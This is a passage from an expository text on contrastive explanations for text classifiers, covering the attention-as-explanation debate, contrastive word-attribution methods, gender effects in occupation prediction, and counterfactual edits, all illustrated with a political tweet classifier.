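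Attention gives one number per word, so a program that shows phrases needs a rule for where a phrase starts and stops. Suppose the words "Lock up the ones breaking" have weights of 0.12, 0.09, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.11, and the program joins neighboring words whose weights are above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.10, it highlights "Lock" and "breaking". At 0.08 it highlights "Lock up" and "breaking", and at 0.02 it highlights all five words as one phrase. A reader may well take "Lock up" as a demand for punishment and see no particular meaning in "breaking", so the cutoff affects what the highlights seem to mean, even though the network's computation doesn't change.

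### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the weights show why a network made its prediction. The weights also pose a problem for contrastive explanations, because the network computes a single set of them and the logits of all the groups depend on the same h. If there were a third group, Libertarian, the highlights for "why Red rather than Blue?" and "why Red rather than Libertarian?" would be identical.

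The attention weights also don't show which group a word favors, or how strongly. With a linear final layer, word t adds αₜ × dₜ to Red's lead over Blue, where αₜ is the word's attention weight and dₜ is how strongly its hidden state favors Red. Suppose "criminals" has a weight of 0.30 and a d of 0.2, while "Folks" has a weight of 0.10 and a d of 3. Then "criminals" adds 0.06 and "Folks" adds 0.30, but an attention display would highlight "criminals" more brightly. A word with a negative d pushes the tweet toward Blue, yet it can be highlighted as brightly as a word that pushes it toward Red.

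Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show something similar with a review that a small attention-based model classified by sentiment. All the methods they compared gave a lot of weight to "questionable", but only attention, whether averaged over the model's parallel attention units or taken at its maximum, ranked "popular" as the most important word. Only two methods showed that a word could count against the prediction. One was LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in output. The other multiplies each word's input values by the output's sensitivity to them. Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for what each method computes on their model and concluded that methods applied after training can capture more than the attention weights do.

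#### The case against

Jain and Wallace started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), in which they tested bidirectional LSTMs, the kind of network TribalGram uses. They argued that if attention weights were faithful explanations, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce different predictions.

For the first test they used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted. One of their datasets consists of tweets that experts had marked for mentions of a drug's side effects. The tweets average 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). On this dataset, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between attention and gradients averaged 0.45. A 20-token tweet contains 190 pairs of tokens, so a tau of 0.45 means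 the two measures would rank about 138 pairs in the same order and 52 in the opposite order. Attention's correlation with leave-one-out scores was lower, at 0.29 for tweets predicted not to mention a side effect and 0.40 for tweets predicted to mention one.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on the tweets rose to 0.71. They suspect that the LSTM had lowered it. The LSTM's hidden state for "laws" also carries information about "breaking" and "Folks", so a large weight on "laws" doesn't mean that the network relied on that word, even though the display shows the weight on that word alone.

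In the second test, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, and often the output barely changed. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative movie review, the original weights were highest for "waste" and the alternative weights were highest for "was", but the model classified the review as negative with the same confidence.

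Shuffling the attention weights did change the prediction for hospital records of diabetic patients, probably because a few words are nearly conclusive evidence of diabetes. The drug tweets also showed somewhat better agreement for this reason. A tweet with #EndGunViolence may behave the same way, since the hashtag alone could settle the label. Attention is least informative when the evidence is spread across several cues, as in the gun-law tweet.

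Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a more lenient test. They looked only at the attention layer and the steps after it, removing the items with the most attention and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. Removing the top item nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of the test cases on their four datasets, neither removal changed the predicted class. They also compared attention with gradients as a way to rank items for removal. In ten of the 16 models whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals to change the decision in over half of the cases. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

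#### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with everything else. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights for each text separately. For a movie review of 179 words, they could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single output, so their success was unsurprising and didn't show that any trained model would produce such weights.

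They also rejected the assumption that only one explanation can be right. In their view, attention gives "an" explanation, and the existence of another doesn't make it false. This is a fair point about rationales in general. The tree in the previous section, for example, had two true rules for the same tweet. But both rules described what the tree would do if the tweet changed. To say the same of a highlighted word, one would need to show that the network's output depends on it.

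To make the challenge fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Its loss was the gap between the two models' predictions minus a multiple of the distance between their attention weights. Such models exist, but on most of the datasets the attention weights couldn't move as far as Jain and Wallace's results had suggested.

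They then tested whether the weights carry useful information by giving them to a much simpler network, which processes each word separately. The table gives this network's F1 scores on two sentiment datasets, one of single sentences averaging 19 tokens and the other of full movie reviews.

| Weights given to the simple network | Sentences | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.812 | 0.863 |
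| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the imitating model | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the most, and the imitator's weights did much worse than no weighting. So the LSTM's weights reflect something about which words matter for the task, but this result doesn't show which words determined any one prediction.

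Of these datasets, the sentences are the closest to tweets in length, and they also give the strongest evidence against attention as an explanation. (Wiegreffe and Pinter left out the drug tweets because some were no longer available.) The imitating model's weights could be changed almost freely with little effect on its predictions. One version had an F1 of 0.823, against 0.831 for the original, although the divergence between the two sets of weights was 0.514, where the maximum is about 0.69. A model that had to weight all words equally still reached 0.822. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention is no explanation for datasets on which equal weights do just as well, because the model doesn't need it. They considered the sentences a borderline case.

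*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) offers a reason why attention weights matter less in single-text tasks, such as classifying a tweet, than in tasks that involve a second text, such as translation. With a single text, attention acts as a gate that lets more or less of each hidden state through, and the encoder can adapt to almost any setting of the gate. When there is a second text, the weights depend on the relation between the two.

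#### Convincing highlights and hidden words

People often like attention highlights. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) review the first three years of the debate and report one experiment in which judges agreed closely on whether the three highest-weighted words in each of 200 samples were relevant to the prediction. They take this agreement as a sign that such words can make a plausible explanation. In another experiment, Pruthi and others trained classifiers on data with a gender bias and penalized attention to pronouns and similar words. The classifiers still used these words, but the attention display no longer showed them, and users wrongly concluded that the classifiers were unbiased.

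The experiment shows that a network can rely on a word while giving it little attention, because the LSTM can pass that word's information through the hidden states of other words. "Folks" could therefore influence TribalGram's label while the display highlighted "criminals", although nobody has suggested that TribalGram's network hides anything.

Bibal and colleagues also describe attempts to improve attention-based explanations. Some researchers changed the training so that each hidden state stays closer to its own word, which made the attention weights more faithful. Others trained the attention to match words that people had marked. This makes users more likely to accept the highlights and sometimes improves predictions, but agreement with people measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

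#### Where the dispute stands

The two sides have moved closer together. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude that attention is a partial signal, useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model, and that only an intervention, which means switching off part of the network and measuring what changes, can show whether a hypothesis is true. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and points out that the early studies mostly concerned classifiers. Its experiments extend the question to models that generate text, by shifting 16 to 24% of the attention and checking whether the behavior changes as predicted. The early studies' focus on classifiers hardly matters for TribalGram, because its network is the kind of classifier they tested.

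Most newer classifiers are transformers, for which two explanation methods have become standard, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with an identity matrix, so that every word keeps part of its own weight, and then multiplies the resulting matrices together. Relevance propagation distributes one class's score backward through the whole network, keeping the total the same at each layer. This second method is better suited to contrastive questions because its result depends on the class it starts from. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reflects a similar trend, using attention alongside gradients.

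Some systems still show raw attention. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case and presents the sentences with the most attention as its explanation. Its developers also removed those sentences and checked how the predictions changed. The same check on TribalGram would involve deleting the highlighted phrases and running the network again. A second check, from Wiegreffe and Pinter, would be to retrain the network with equal attention weights. If its accuracy stayed near 0.80, there would be little reason to show anyone the weights. The published comparison with the single-task baseline can't show whether the weights matter, because it changes the training tasks and keeps the attention.

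### One view, two models

Even perfect highlights would not connect the phrases to the rule, because the phrases come from a network that takes only the words as input and the rule comes from a tree that does not use the words at all. The rule "Red rather than Blue because it does not appeal to fairness" can be correct about the tree, in that changing Fairness would change the leaf, even though the analyst learns nothing about the network from it.

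A reader will take the highlighted phrases as evidence for the rule. For the gun-law tweet they can't be, because the rule refers to something missing from the tweet, which a program can't highlight. A reader who sees this rule next to "Lock up the ones breaking the laws" will probably still connect the two, perhaps by deciding that a call for punishment is the opposite of an appeal to fairness, even though neither model computed that connection.

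The two models may predict different groups for the same tweet. The network classifies about 80% of tweets correctly. Ahn and colleagues don't report the tree's accuracy, but suppose it is also 80%. With only two groups, the predictions differ whenever exactly one model is wrong. That could happen on anywhere from 0% of tweets, if both models misclassify the same ones, to 40%, if they never misclassify the same one. When the predictions differ, the rule would give a reason for one group, while the highlights would come from a prediction of the other.

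*Tribe or Not?* also leaves unclear whether there is one tree for all the tweets or a new local tree for each. With one tree, a single accuracy figure would be a reasonable start, and two tweets with the same attribute values would always get the same rule. With local trees, each rationale would need its own figure, and each tree could be fitted only to the few hand-coded tweets that resemble the one being explained. In either case, accuracy is the right measure only if the tree is itself a classifier. If its rules are meant to explain the network, the right measure is fidelity.

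Using one model for both parts would be a simple way to close the gap. The network could predict the seven attributes from the words, and the tree could then classify the tweet from those predictions alone. The highlighted phrases would have to explain the attribute predictions, so the phrases and the rule would describe two stages of the same decision. This might reduce accuracy somewhat, since anything the seven attributes don't capture, including "Folks", could no longer influence the label directly.

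### Three interviews

Ahn and colleagues evaluated TribalGram in three interviews with domain experts and report that the tools gave a richer understanding of the groups. Interviews are a good way to learn whether analysts can use a complicated display and what they would use it for. But an expert on politics can judge only whether a rationale is plausible, not whether it is faithful, and Ahn and colleagues did not test whether the rules or the phrases were faithful.

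## Scoring words by the difference between two groups' scores

Attention highlights like TribalGram's are the same for every foil, but word scores computed from the logits can change with the foil. Several methods estimate how much a word adds to one group's logit, and most of them become contrastive if we subtract the word's score for one group from its score for the other.

### Three ways to score a word

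The most direct method is erasure. A program removes one word from the post, runs the classifier again and records how far the group's logit falls. If Red's logit is 2.0 for the gun-law tweet and 1.2 without "criminals", that word scores 0.8. If removing a word raises the logit, the word's score is negative. A sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data, so Jacovi and colleagues replace the word with a mask token, a placeholder used in the earlier training of models such as RoBERTa.

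Erasure can give low scores to two words that carry the same evidence, because removing either one may change little. It also needs one extra run per word, which takes little time for a tweet of 22 words but much more for long documents.

Gradient times input avoids the extra runs. A neural classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient of Red's logit is a second list, which shows how fast the logit changes as each number in the embedding increases. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get the word's score. With an embedding of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.5, 0.2), the score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every word. But a gradient describes tiny changes, and removing a word is a large one, so *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig,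 2022) treats gradient scores as an approximation to what erasure measures directly.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the logit itself. It starts at the output and shares the logit among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each one contributed. It then shares out each unit's portion in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the words:

R(i) = Σⱼ (contribution of i to j ÷ total input to j) × R(j)

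Here R(i) is the relevance of unit i, and the sum runs over the units j that unit i feeds into. Suppose two hidden units contribute 3.0 and −1.0 to Red's logit of 2.0. These contributions are the units' relevances. If the first unit got two thirds of its input from "criminals" and one third from "Folks", those words receive relevances of 2.0 and 1.0. If the second unit got all of its input from "laws", that word receives −1.0. The three word scores add up to the logit of 2.0.

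Transformers complicate this because some of their steps multiply two computed quantities instead of adding up contributions. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compare two solutions in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. The older one treats the attention weights as constants. A newer variant, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to each of the two factors. Bias terms, the constants that a network adds in many layers, absorb some relevance, so with the older rule the word scores add up exactly to the logit only if all biases are zero. AttnLRP also does not preserve the exact total where the attention weights pass through a softmax.

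### Subtracting the foil's score

All three methods can explain the fact's logit minus the foil's instead of the fact's logit alone. Yin and Neubig did this for erasure and gradient times input. Their contrastive erasure score is the drop in the fact's logit minus the drop in the foil's, and their contrastive version of gradient times input uses the gradient of the difference between the two logits. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues did the same with LRP for transformer text classifiers in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023), distributing the logit difference backward from the top of the network.

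Here is an invented post and a classifier with three groups, A, B and C. The classifier predicts A.

| | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole post | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Word 1 masked | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Word 2 masked | 1.6 | 1.8 | −1.0 |

The erasure scores depend on the question:

| Question | Word 1 | Word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Why A? | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Why A rather than B? | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7 |
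| Why A rather than C? | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 |

Word 1 has the highest score for A alone and for A against C. But it supports B exactly as much as it supports A, so it doesn't explain why the classifier chose A over B. That choice depends on word 2, and masking word 2 changes the prediction to B. If A is Red, B is Libertarian and C is Blue, word 1 might be part of an objection to gun laws and word 2 part of a demand for punishment. If a user asked why the post was classified as Red rather than Libertarian, the ordinary scores would rank word 1 highest, even though word 2 made the difference.

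A contrastive score of zero can mean that a word had no effect, or that it strongly supported both groups. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) therefore reports the two parts of the difference separately. The paper scores visual features in images, but the same idea applies to words. Word 1 is shared evidence for A and B, and one-sided evidence when the foil is C. Word 2 is directly contrastive between A and B, since it raises one logit and lowers the other. In the paper's explanation of why a classifier chose beagle rather than English foxhound, two breeds it often confused, several important features supported both breeds, so their effects partly canceled out. When the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier confused with the beagle less often, more of the features clearly favored the beagle.

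For all three methods, the contrastive score is the fact's score minus the foil's. A program can score the words once for each group and use those scores to answer the contrastive question for any pair of groups. Subtracting signed scores also avoids much of van der Waa and colleagues' objection to comparing two ranked lists of features, since it compares the scores' sizes and signs instead of their ranks.

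Subtracting the two scores doesn't work for a fourth method, the gradient norm, which adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Suppose a word's gradient is (0.3, −0.2) for the fact and (−0.3, 0.2) for the foil. Both norms are 0.5, so subtracting them gives zero, although the word has opposite effects on the two groups' scores. Yin and Neubig instead subtract the gradients before taking the norm, which gives (0.6, −0.4) and a norm of 1.0. Even then, the score can't show which group the word is evidence for.

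Yin and Neubig designed their methods for language models, which predict the next word from tens of thousands of options. In their main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient scores usually give the most weight to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". The word "dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when it is "walking".

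They also tested the scores on pairs of sentences in which one known word determines which form of another word is grammatical. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Overall, the contrastive scores matched the known words better than the ordinary scores, which didn't always do better than random numbers.

Their user study was less convincing. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Making the scores contrastive raised their accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% with gradient times input, and from 63.1% to 64.6% with erasure. Yin and Neubig report these gains as statistically significant after adjusting for differences between participants and word pairs. But with about 800 answers per condition, the raw difference between two conditions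 has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the gains could easily be smaller than they look, or absent. The students' opinions changed more, as they called ordinary erasure scores useful 46.5% of the time and contrastive ones 64.9% of the time.

### One direction between two groups

Jacovi and colleagues approach the contrast through the classifier's last step, where it multiplies the encoded text h by a row of weights for each group. They subtract the foil's row from the fact's:

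u = w(fact) − w(foil)

The product u · h is then the fact's lead over the foil. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both logits, so it can't affect which of the two is higher. Jacovi and colleagues remove that part by projecting h onto u:

P(h) = (u · h / u · u) u

For example, if a text has h = (3, 1) and the weights are (1, 1) for A, (1, −1) for B and (0.5, 0) for C, the logits are 4, 2 and 1.5. For A against B, u = (0, 2), and projecting h onto u gives (0, 1). This removes the first component of h, which added 3 to the logits of both A and B. The new logits are 1, −1 and 0, so A's logit is still 2 higher than B's.

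To measure how much a word or some other property matters, Jacovi and colleagues use the pairwise probability, which is the probability of the fact when only the fact and the foil are considered. They compute it before and after removing the property and take the difference:

δ = p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)) − q(fact) / (q(fact) + q(foil))

The probabilities before the removal are p, and those after it are q. In the case with two masked words, the pairwise probability of A against B starts at 62%. Removing word 1 leaves it at 62%, so δ is 0, and removing word 2 lowers it to 45%, so δ is 0.17. The pairwise probability of A against C starts at 95%, and δ is 0.07 for word 1 and 0.02 for word 2.

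The measure therefore preserves the order of words within each foil but can change it across foils. Word 1 reduces A's lead over C by 1.0, and word 2 reduces A's lead over B by 0.7, but δ is larger for word 2 because A's lead over B was much narrower than its lead over C. This ordering makes sense if the aim is to find what could have changed the result.

#### What the projection leaves unchanged

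The pairwise probability turns out to be a function of u · h alone. Both softmax probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, and dividing through by the fact's term leaves the logistic function, σ:

p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z(fact) − z(foil)))) = σ(u · h)

Here z is a logit. Projecting h onto u doesn't change u · h:

u · P(h) = (u · h / u · u)(u · u) = u · h

The projection therefore has no effect on δ, although Jacovi and colleagues describe applying it after masking a word and before computing the score. When they test the projection by itself, they acknowledge this and switch to a different measure. A bias term in the last layer would add the same constant to δ with or without the projection. The difference between two logits is enough to rank the words in a tweet.

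The projection can still show how much of a whole prediction depends on one comparison. In the example with h = (3, 1), the original probabilities of A, B and C are 82%, 11% and 7%. After the projection they are 67%, 9% and 24%. A's share of the combined probability of A and B is 88% both times, but C's probability more than triples because the direction from B to A lacks the information the classifier needs to rule out C.

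Jacovi and colleagues measured this kind of change with a symmetrized Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Their classifier predicts occupations from short biographies. For people it labeled attorneys, keeping only the attorney-paralegal direction gave a divergence of 2.195, while keeping only the attorney-DJ direction gave 0.528. Keeping the DJ direction changed the probabilities less, probably because the features that separate attorneys from DJs also separate them from most other occupations, while those that separate them from paralegals are more specialized.

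The direction u can also be compared with other directions in the network, such as one that tracks a person's gender.

### Gender in predicted occupations

The biographies come from the BIOS dataset. Jacovi and colleagues used 27 of its 28 occupations, dropping "model" because its labels were unreliable. For example, one biography in that class described an actor as "a model vegetarian". Their classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, classified 87.5% of the test biographies correctly. After checking the method on planted words, they used it to find which occupations the classifier tells apart by gender.

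To remove gender, they trained a simple linear model to predict it from h, deleted the direction that model used, and repeated this until no linear model could recover gender. Then they computed δ for every pair of occupations. These pairs had the largest values:

| Question | δ | Share of men (fact, foil) |
|---|---|---|
| Why paralegal rather than attorney? | 0.804 | 9%, 62% |
| Why professor rather than teacher? | 0.225 | 55%, 41% |
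| Why accountant rather than psychologist? | 0.108 | 63%, 37% |
| Why nurse rather than physician? | 0.084 | 9%, 47% |
| Why teacher rather than poet? | 0.072 | 41%, 53% |

The first value is so large that the average pairwise probability of paralegal must have ended below 0.2, since a probability can't start above 1. Without the gender information, the classifier would have favored attorney for most of the people it had called paralegals. Comparing u with the gender direction confirmed that the "male" side supports attorney over paralegal. A list of important words for "paralegal" alone could have missed this, because gender does little to separate paralegals from most of the other occupations.

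Part of the 0.804 may not be about gender, though. Most paralegals in the data are women, so any sign that somebody is a paralegal rather than an attorney also helps to predict gender. Deleting everything predictive of gender could therefore delete some legitimate evidence about the job. When Jacovi and colleagues masked only names and pronouns, δ for paralegal against attorney was 0.105, which is the largest value they report from that test but about an eighth of 0.804. Some of the gap must come from other gendered words, but the two tests don't show how much.

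The reverse question had a different answer, as it did with foil trees. For people labeled attorneys, masking names and pronouns gave a δ of only −0.002 against paralegal, meaning that these words slightly favored paralegal on average. Paralegals are 91% female, so a female name is strong evidence for that occupation. Attorneys are a mix of men and women, whose names have opposite effects that mostly cancel in the average.

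Jacovi and colleagues found the same dependence on the foil when classifying whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When all the content words in the second sentence also appear in the first, classifiers tend to predict that it follows. Removing the information about shared words gave a δ of 0.433 for "follows" against "neither", but only 0.006 for "follows" against "contradicts". Shared words behave much like word 1 in the invented case, which separates A from C but not from B.

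They also looked at ordinary explanations, which state no foil. In the examples they printed, the most important word was usually the same as in the contrastive explanation for one of the two possible foils. An ordinary explanation may therefore be a contrastive one with an unstated foil.

### When there are only two groups

With only Red and Blue, the probability of Red is already a pairwise probability:

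p(Red) = σ(z(Red) − z(Blue))

With two groups, Red's probability p depends only on Red's lead, which is Red's logit minus Blue's. The logistic function always rises with the lead, so the word whose removal reduces the lead most also reduces p most. Gradients also give the same ranking for p and the lead, because the gradient of p equals the gradient of the lead times p(1 − p), which is the same for every word in the tweet. The ranking of words is therefore the same for "Why Red?" and "Why Red rather than Blue?", provided that the first question is about Red's probability.

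A user may still have another foil in mind. Someone who asks why a tweet about soup was labeled Red probably wants to know why it wasn't labeled "not political". A classifier with only two groups can't provide that contrast, because it labels every tweet Red or Blue.

The two questions can have different answers if a program explains Red's logit instead of its probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the probabilities. For example, suppose a tweet has logits of 1.2 for Red and 0.4 for Blue. If the network is changed so that "Folks" adds 3 to both, the logits become 4.2 and 3.4, but Red's probability stays at 69%. Erasure on Red's logit now gives "Folks" a score of 3.0, which would probably make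 it the top word in the tweet, although it has no influence on the prediction. Erasure on the difference between the logits gives it a score of zero.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered image classifier. The alteration makes the logits depend strongly on one corner of the last feature map but leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Training would not correct this dependence, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

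Ordinary classifiers with two groups seldom behave like this, because each training example changes Red's and Blue's rows of weights by equal and opposite amounts. The sum of the two rows therefore stays about where it started, usually near zero, so each row ends up close to the negative of the other. Red's lead is then roughly twice Red's logit, and the two kinds of word score differ only by a factor of about two. This fits the near-perfect agreement of 0.99 that Eberle and colleagues measured on two-class sentiment tasks. They suggest that LRP already contrasts one class with the other when there is only one alternative.

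Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of single logits look sensible when they could be almost anything. They propose that a class's logit partly reflects how typical the input is of that class, and their experiments with images support this. If the same holds for text, the word "gun" could raise Red's logit because Red tweets often mention guns, even if a rival group's tweets mention them just as often. This matters more with three or more groups, because two of them can share a lot of evidence against the rest.

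#### More groups and no named foil

If there are more than two groups and nobody names a foil, explaining the fact's probability still gives a contrastive answer. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, re-examine a result by Wang and Wang, who showed that for most gradient-based methods this amounts to a weighted contrast with all the other classes:

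score = score for the fact − Σ α(s) × score for class s

The weights α(s) are the softmax probabilities of the other classes with the fact left out, so the most probable of them count most. For the invented post with groups A, B and C, the weights are 0.92 for B and 0.08 for C. Applied to the erasure scores, the formula gives 0.08 for word 1 and 0.68 for word 2, close to their scores for A against B. Word 2 also matters more to A's probability, which falls from 60% to 44% when word 2 is masked but only to 57% when word 1 is masked. The answer to "why A?" is therefore word 1 for the logit but word 2 for the probability, and a display should make clear which it shows.

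Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the main results with image classifiers. Changing pixels according to the gradient of a class's logit raised the logit, while changing them according to the weighted contrast raised the class's probability and the accuracy. In another experiment, they blurred bird photographs except for the regions that an explanation marked as favoring the second most likely species. That species' share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 29% to 46% with ordinary explanations and to 76% with contrastive ones. The algebra is the same for any softmax classifier, but it is unknown whether the gain would be as large for tweets.

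### Large language models as classifiers

People now often classify posts by asking a large language model to answer "Red" or "Blue". The model's final layer has one row for every token in its vocabulary, rather than one per group, and the label is whichever token it generates next.

Many explanations of such labels use a single logit. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), for example, has LLaMA and Qwen models generate a one-token label such as "0" or "1" and traces that token's logit back to the words of the prompt. For models of this kind, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, a scoring method that combines gradients with attention.

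A single logit is a worse choice here than in a two-group classifier. The model scores "Red" against thousands of tokens that nobody would consider as labels, so part of its logit reflects that a label belongs at that point in the text. The instruction "Answer Red or Blue" may raise both labels' logits far more than anything in the tweet does, much as "from" favored any word ending in "-ing". The two labels' rows also weren't trained only against each other, so there is no reason to expect them to be mirror images. Subtracting Blue's logit removes whatever the two labels have in common, and the pairwise probability is still the logistic function of the difference, however large the vocabulary is. Eberle and colleagues used the difference between label tokens for generative models in 2023.

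The largest recent study of this kind of subtraction, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers mistakes in generated text rather than classification. It uses AttnLRP to explain the difference between the logit of a wrong token that a language model wrote and the logit of a better token. In one case, a small Qwen3 model used a comma after the user had forbidden commas. Plain gradients gave the most weight to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which described the requested text, while AttnLRP gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas".

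In 60 such cases, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model stopped preferring the wrong option. They had to mask an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with an older form of LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. This is good evidence that LRP finds tokens that affect the model's choice. It doesn't show how much the subtraction helped, because all the scores they compared were contrastive.

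Their biggest practical difficulty was choosing the foil. They accepted a foil only if substituting it made the model continue correctly, and 17% to 41% of the failures passed all their filters, depending on the benchmark. A classifier's labels supply the foils in advance, so this problem mostly disappears. Some difficulty remains if a label takes several tokens, because the subtraction has to be done at the first token where the two labels differ.

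Other problems with word scores remain when one group's scores are subtracted from another's. The token that marks the beginning of the text often gets a very large share of the relevance, and Tan and colleagues leave it out when they scale their displays, so readers can't see how much of the score went to it. In 23 of the 57 failures from three of the benchmarks, the word scores gave no clue to the mistake. Deciding what counted as a clue was also hard. Two annotators agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their criteria.

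Tan and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning for most of their tests, because it made errors harder to trace. If a model reasons before it writes "Red", the last line of that reasoning may largely determine the label, and the highest word scores will then be in that line instead of in the tweet.

Gradients and LRP require access to a model's internals. Erasure requires only the label probabilities, and *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes a version for language models. The prompt lists all the possible labels, which is meant to bring out the words that separate them. The program masks several random words at a time, records the model's probability for the correct label, and solves a set of linear equations to find each word's contribution. For a 22-word tweet, it would mask between 2 and 12 words per run. Masking words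 together can reveal overlapping evidence that erasing them one at a time would miss. But the score explains the probability of one label against all the others, so with three groups, a program would need to use the pairwise probability to compare that label with a single foil.

For smaller transformer classifiers, *Contrast-CAT* (2025) scores words by comparing the network's internal activations for a text with its activations for texts from other classes. On four sets of reviews, removing the words it scored lowest disturbed the output less than doing the same with any of eleven other methods. Unlike subtracting two logits, though, this method needs other texts, and its scores depend on which ones it uses. The O-contrast has the same problem, since a different tweet Y can change the answer.

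## Editing a post until the predicted group changes

Word scores show how much each word counted toward Red rather than Blue, but they don't show what a Blue version of the tweet would look like. A program can produce one by editing the tweet and rerunning the classifier until the label changes from the fact (Red) to the foil (Blue). Researchers call the edited text a counterfactual. The smallest edit that changes the label should show what the prediction depended on, since the rest of the tweet is compatible with the other label.

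For a post x and a classifier f, the program looks for the text x′ that solves

minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = foil

where d measures how far apart two texts are. In practice, an edit has to meet three demands:

- **It flips the label.** The flip rate is the share of posts for which the edit produces the foil. If someone asks why the tweet isn't Blue, an edit that turns it Libertarian doesn't count.
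- **It is small.** A common measure is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. Changing "won't stop criminals" to "will save lives" replaces three of the gun-law tweet's 22 words, so its size is 0.14.
- **It leaves fluent text.** One test is to compare how well a language model predicts the words of the edited and original texts. A ratio near 1 means that they read about equally naturally.

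An edit can easily meet two of the three demands. Replacing the whole tweet with "Background checks save lives" would probably flip the label and read well, but it wouldn't show which part of the original mattered. Replacing "won't" with "equality" might flip the label with a single change, but the result would be unnatural, and a classifier's response to broken text may have little to do with how it treats ordinary tweets. *CREST* (2023) adds diversity as a fourth demand and reports that optimizing directly for closeness can make edits less fluent and less likely to flip the label.

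### Building up from the foil

Jacovi and Goldberg propose contrastive highlights in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. This method uses only words already in the post. The user picks a part of the post that they think supports the foil, and the classifier labels that part alone. If the label is the foil, a program looks for the fewest other words from the post that change the label back to the fact when added.

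Suppose a user thinks "another gun law" sounds Blue, and the classifier labels those three words Blue. The program then tries adding each of the other 19 words, one at a time. If adding "Folks" alone restores Red, "Folks" is a contrastive highlight. If no single word works, there are 171 pairs to try, then 969 triples, so a full search is practical only when a few words suffice. If the classifier had instead labeled "another gun law" Red, the user would have learned that it doesn't treat those words as evidence for Blue.

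In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, their classifier wrongly labeled a news item about a flaw in Siemens cellphones as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the classifier labeled it business. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the mistake, so three equally short edits changed the label.

The search guarantees that no shorter addition to the chosen part would change the prediction. But it requires a classifier that can handle fragments, so Jacovi and Goldberg trained theirs on randomly highlighted texts as well as whole ones. If an existing tweet classifier were retrained this way, the highlights would explain the retrained classifier rather than the original.

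### What the post doesn't mention

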